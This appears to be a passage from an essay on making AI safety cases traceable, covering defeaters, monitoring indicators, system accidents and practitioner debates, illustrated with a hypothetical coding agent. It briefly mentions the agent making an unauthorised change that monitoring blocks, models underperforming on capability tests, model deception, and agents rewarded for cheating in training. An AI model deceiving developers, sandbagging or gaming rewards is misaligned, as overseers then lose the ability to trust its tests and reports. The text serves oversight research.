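The simplest way for a company to prepare for a failure is to write, next to each claim in its safety case, a result that would lead it to withdraw that claim.

| Claim | Result that would withdraw it |
|---|---|
| C1. The list of abilities covers every route | Anyone finds a route that needs no listed ability. |
| C2. The tasks would reveal any listed ability | A model known to have a listed ability solves none of the tasks. |
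| C3. The model tried | It solves ten or more of the tasks after brief training on correct examples. |
| C4. The records show 0 of 200 | A second reader finds a solved task in the records. |
| C5. The scoring was right | Somebody scoring by hand finds a solved task marked as a failure. |
| C6. The deployed system is the tested one | The model files or settings differ in a way that nobody has tested. |
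| C7. Abilities will not grow | The agent solves a task in a monthly retest. |

Some of these results weaken the grounds for a claim without proving it false. A model may solve ten tasks after training because the training taught it something, but the company would no longer have good grounds for saying that the model had tried. Choosing the number of tasks beforehand stops the company from deciding afterwards that ten was too few.

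If the people writing a safety case can't think of any result that would count against a claim, that can be a reason to withdraw it. The imaginary firm RobotCorp withdrew its inherited claim about human oversight for this reason, although nobody had shown it to be false.

### Recording doubts as well as claims

In eliminative argumentation, an author builds confidence in a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and removing them one at a time. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, such as a report that the same model got round similar controls elsewhere. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a crash in the scoring software. An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning, such as overlooking that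 a model can fail a task it is able to do. An investigator who finds these in the file knows whether to recheck a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them.

Searching for defeaters also works against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence for what one already believes. *Assurance 2.0* compares this search to looking for hazards in engineering, and recommends asking how well the same evidence would support the opposite claim.

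Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) say in *Defeater Cards* that companies record defeaters haphazardly. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good records, and designed a one-page card with sections for what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the company is dealing with it. Some defeaters in the literature amounted to "unless it doesn't work", and anyone filling in the card has to say how the system might fail.

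One of the two worked examples involves a drone that must detect other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the assumption that combining radar, cameras and radio signals would make detection more reliable. The card records that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors, that this happened in 15 per cent of 100 test missions, and that the remedy isn't available on every aircraft. These details would help an investigator after a collision. But an investigator also relies on labels to trace a doubt to a claim, and here the labels don't match. The card attaches the doubt to claim C3.2, while the text of the paper calls the claim G1.2 and words it slightly differently.

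Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on users. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which classifies doubts found in published cases, reports no user tests either. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company records many trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Independent review offers some protection against this. Google DeepMind had acknowledged only half of the 20 defeaters that its outside reviewers listed, though this is one example and the reviewers were looking for faults.

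### Watching the claims while the system is in use

A company can also watch for signs that a claim is becoming false. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposes basing these signs on the assumptions behind the original safety analysis, which must therefore be recorded. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book on system safety, she says engineers should store the assumptions where others can easily find them when the system or its surroundings change. Many safety cases leave their assumptions unstated, so working out what a change affects becomes what *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls "detective work".

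For the coding agent, the indicators could be the results in the table above, though these can raise false alarms. If the company checks all seven every month and each check has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in six months is 1 − 0.98⁴², or 57 per cent. A company that shuts everything down at each alarm will soon be tempted to ignore alarms. It would do better to restrict the agent at the first alarm, repeat the check, and withdraw the claim if the result is the same.

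Some engineers go further and propose dynamic safety cases, which the company updates continually with evidence from use. AI systems need this more than most systems do. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a company often runs its product on a model that another firm can change without notice. Such a change could suddenly make C6 false. They propose linking claims to live measurements and keeping each approved version of a case in a registry, which would let an investigator see which version was in force on the day of an incident. Their example is a government system for assessing tenders.

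Gohar and colleagues point out that somebody has to specify the triggers for automatic updating beforehand. A program that compares model files every hour will detect a changed file, but it won't detect when engineers start using the agent for a new kind of work.

### Separate legs and near misses

Two legs that share few premises are less likely to fail together, but when they do, the failure is harder to trace because each possible explanation is a pair of false premises. The deleted table has 21 such pairs.

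The advantage for tracing comes earlier, when only one leg fails. Suppose the monitoring software blocks an unauthorised change that would otherwise have gone through. T is still true and no customer has lost anything, but the block shows that at least one of C1 to C7 is false. The investigator then has seven claims to check instead of 21 pairs, and she can check them before any harm occurs. This works only if the company treats every block as a failure of the inability argument rather than as a success for its monitoring.

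### The evidence that any of this works

There is little evidence that safety cases work, and even less about ways of making them traceable. According to Habli and colleagues, most of the evidence comes from a 2017 review by Rinehart and colleagues, which drew on published papers and interviews with practitioners. Few of the papers contained systematic data. The review identified seven claimed benefits of safety cases, such as organising information better than conventional methods, but none concerns finding the fault after a failure.

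Habli and colleagues say evidence is lacking partly because companies rarely share their safety cases, and because no manager will pay for two versions of the same safety work so that researchers can compare them. They recommend studying how a safety case changes what engineers do and testing rival explanations against each other, including unflattering ones.

Traceability would be easier to test than safety, because researchers could use invented failures. They could write a safety case with one false claim, describe an incident that the claim would explain, and ask engineers to find the claim. Half of the engineers would also get the withdrawal results and recorded defeaters. If these raised the share who found the claim from 40 to 70 per cent, about 42 engineers in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the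 records didn't help, that would be a good reason to stop spending money on them. Even if they did, the trial would not prove that they help with real incidents, where nobody knows how many claims are false.

### How finely to divide a case

If a claim is hard to test, an author may want to divide it into smaller ones. C2 could become three claims, one for each group of listed abilities, plus a warrant that the three groups cover the whole list. With a confidence of 0.95 in each smaller claim and 0.98 in the warrant, and assuming independence, the confidence in C2 is 0.95³ × 0.98, or about 0.84. The first reviewer had given C2 0.85, so dividing it hardly changes her confidence. An investigator can now test each group separately.

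If the groups are badly chosen, confidence in the warrant might be only 0.80, and the total falls to 0.69. The investigator then has another possible source of the failure to check, which exists only because of how the author divided the claim. Every division needs such a warrant, which takes time to write and check. A good working rule is to divide a claim only when some available test could show that one part is false and another true.

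Detail also makes a case harder to read. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends keeping the main argument about risk separate from the reasons for trusting its evidence, such as the competence of the staff. The case includes those reasons only for the steps that need them, and links those steps to the supporting material. An investigator can then trace a possible cause of the accident through a short argument and open the supporting material only for the steps she suspects.

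### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson (2004), in *Software System Safety*, raises a more basic difficulty. She distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from system accidents, which arise from interactions between components, possibly without any of them failing. Thomas (2016) gives the Boeing 787 battery fires as an example. The aircraft's software shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, so the smoke could not be redirected out of the cabin. The software met all its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

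In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby states the problem in logical terms. Engineers show that components A and B together have a safety property P, and that a third component C has a property Q. When they combine all three, C may affect how A and B interact, so the whole system can lack P even though A and B behave correctly and C still has Q. Rushby says this is why the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

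The coding agent could cause an accident of this kind. Suppose the company lets it reorganise tables on a test server without approval, and a program copies the test server's layout to the live database every night. One evening the agent removes a table from the test server, as it is allowed to, and by morning the live table has gone too. The agent followed its instructions, the copying program worked as designed, and the monitoring software checked for direct changes to the live database and detected none. An investigator who checks each part against its specification will find nothing wrong.

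A complete list of premises does contain a false claim in this case, namely C1, because the agent needed none of the abilities that C1 lists as necessary for an unauthorised change. More generally, if the claims about the parts are true and the conclusion is false, the warrant that those claims together establish safety must be false. So the failure can still be traced to a false claim despite Leveson's objection, but the result is much less useful. The same warrant would be false in any such accident, and knowing this doesn't identify the copying program. To find the program, the investigator has to reconstruct how the parts affected one another.

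She also cannot check every possible interaction beforehand. The reviewers of DeepMind's case described a system of 11 components, which form 55 pairs and 2,036 groups of two or more. Rushby attributes surprises from such interactions to ignorance, because engineers analyse simplified descriptions and some systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself. Aircraft designers reduce the problem by restricting the routes through which components can affect one another. The company could do the same by removing the copying program's access to the live database.

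In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson also wants accident models to go beyond assigning blame and to include social and organisational causes. A search for false claims can easily stop before it reaches these causes. In the example, somebody would still have to ask why the people who gave the agent its permissions did not know about the copying program.

### The reply from safety case practitioners

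In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson criticised safety cases more directly, writing that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed the paper, found this claim unsubstantiated. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so a fair comparison would need similar operations with and without safety cases.

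Her other criticisms are harder to dismiss. According to Hawkins, they concern confirmation bias, safety cases written after the design is finished, and safety cases written only because a rule requires them. Habli and colleagues deny that engineers always write the case at the end, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry.

Hawkins thinks the remedy is a better process, since the existing notations are good enough. In his process, the writer of a case looks for challenges to each level of the argument and deals with them before writing the next level. Independent reviewers examine the case, and the company updates it while the system is in use. In his example, the claim that an insulin pump is safe for routine use rests on claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before the writer goes further, a challenger could ask whether a hazard is missing from the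 hazard log.

This example also partly answers Leveson's point about interactions. The argument starts from what could harm the patient, so an engineer who asks what could cause an overdose can consider any combination of parts. An argument that went through the parts one by one would be much more likely to miss a combination. But the engineer still has to think of the combinations, and a method for finding them would help. In *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani use Leveson's own technique, STPA, which searches for hazardous control actions and the situations that could lead to them. Applied to the coding agent, STPA might have led somebody to ask what happens when a permitted deletion on the test server reaches the copying program.

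### How AI researchers build their cases

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers tend to write the safety case at the end, from test results, which is close to one of Leveson's objections. They point out that tests on an aircraft engine, such as firing birds at it, are only one part of the argument. They add that none of the AI safety case papers they cite had been through formal peer review.

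They also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as one for pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. The stages affect one another, so a reader who sees only one case may miss a danger that arises from their combination. Investigators have some reason to want separate cases, which narrow the search for what failed. The best compromise is probably a single argument with labelled stages and an explicit claim about what each stage assumes about the others.

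In Feakins and colleagues' own example, the top-level goal is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two dangers, deceptive behaviour by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, and the argument for each covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. If a model deceived its developer, an investigator could begin with the claims about development. But they present the example as an illustration, and it covers only two of many possible dangers, so a catastrophe could come from another danger even if every claim about these two were true.

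Their criticism is convincing about tracing. Training had rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating, and a case based only on tests has no claim that this fact could contradict. It is less clear that claims about training would make an AI system as safe as an aircraft engine. An engineer can usually explain why a thicker blade survives a bird, but AI developers often can't explain why a change in training altered a model's behaviour. They could still write "we did not reward the model for breaking rules" and check it against the training records. If the claim was false, they would know which part of the training to repeat without those rewards.
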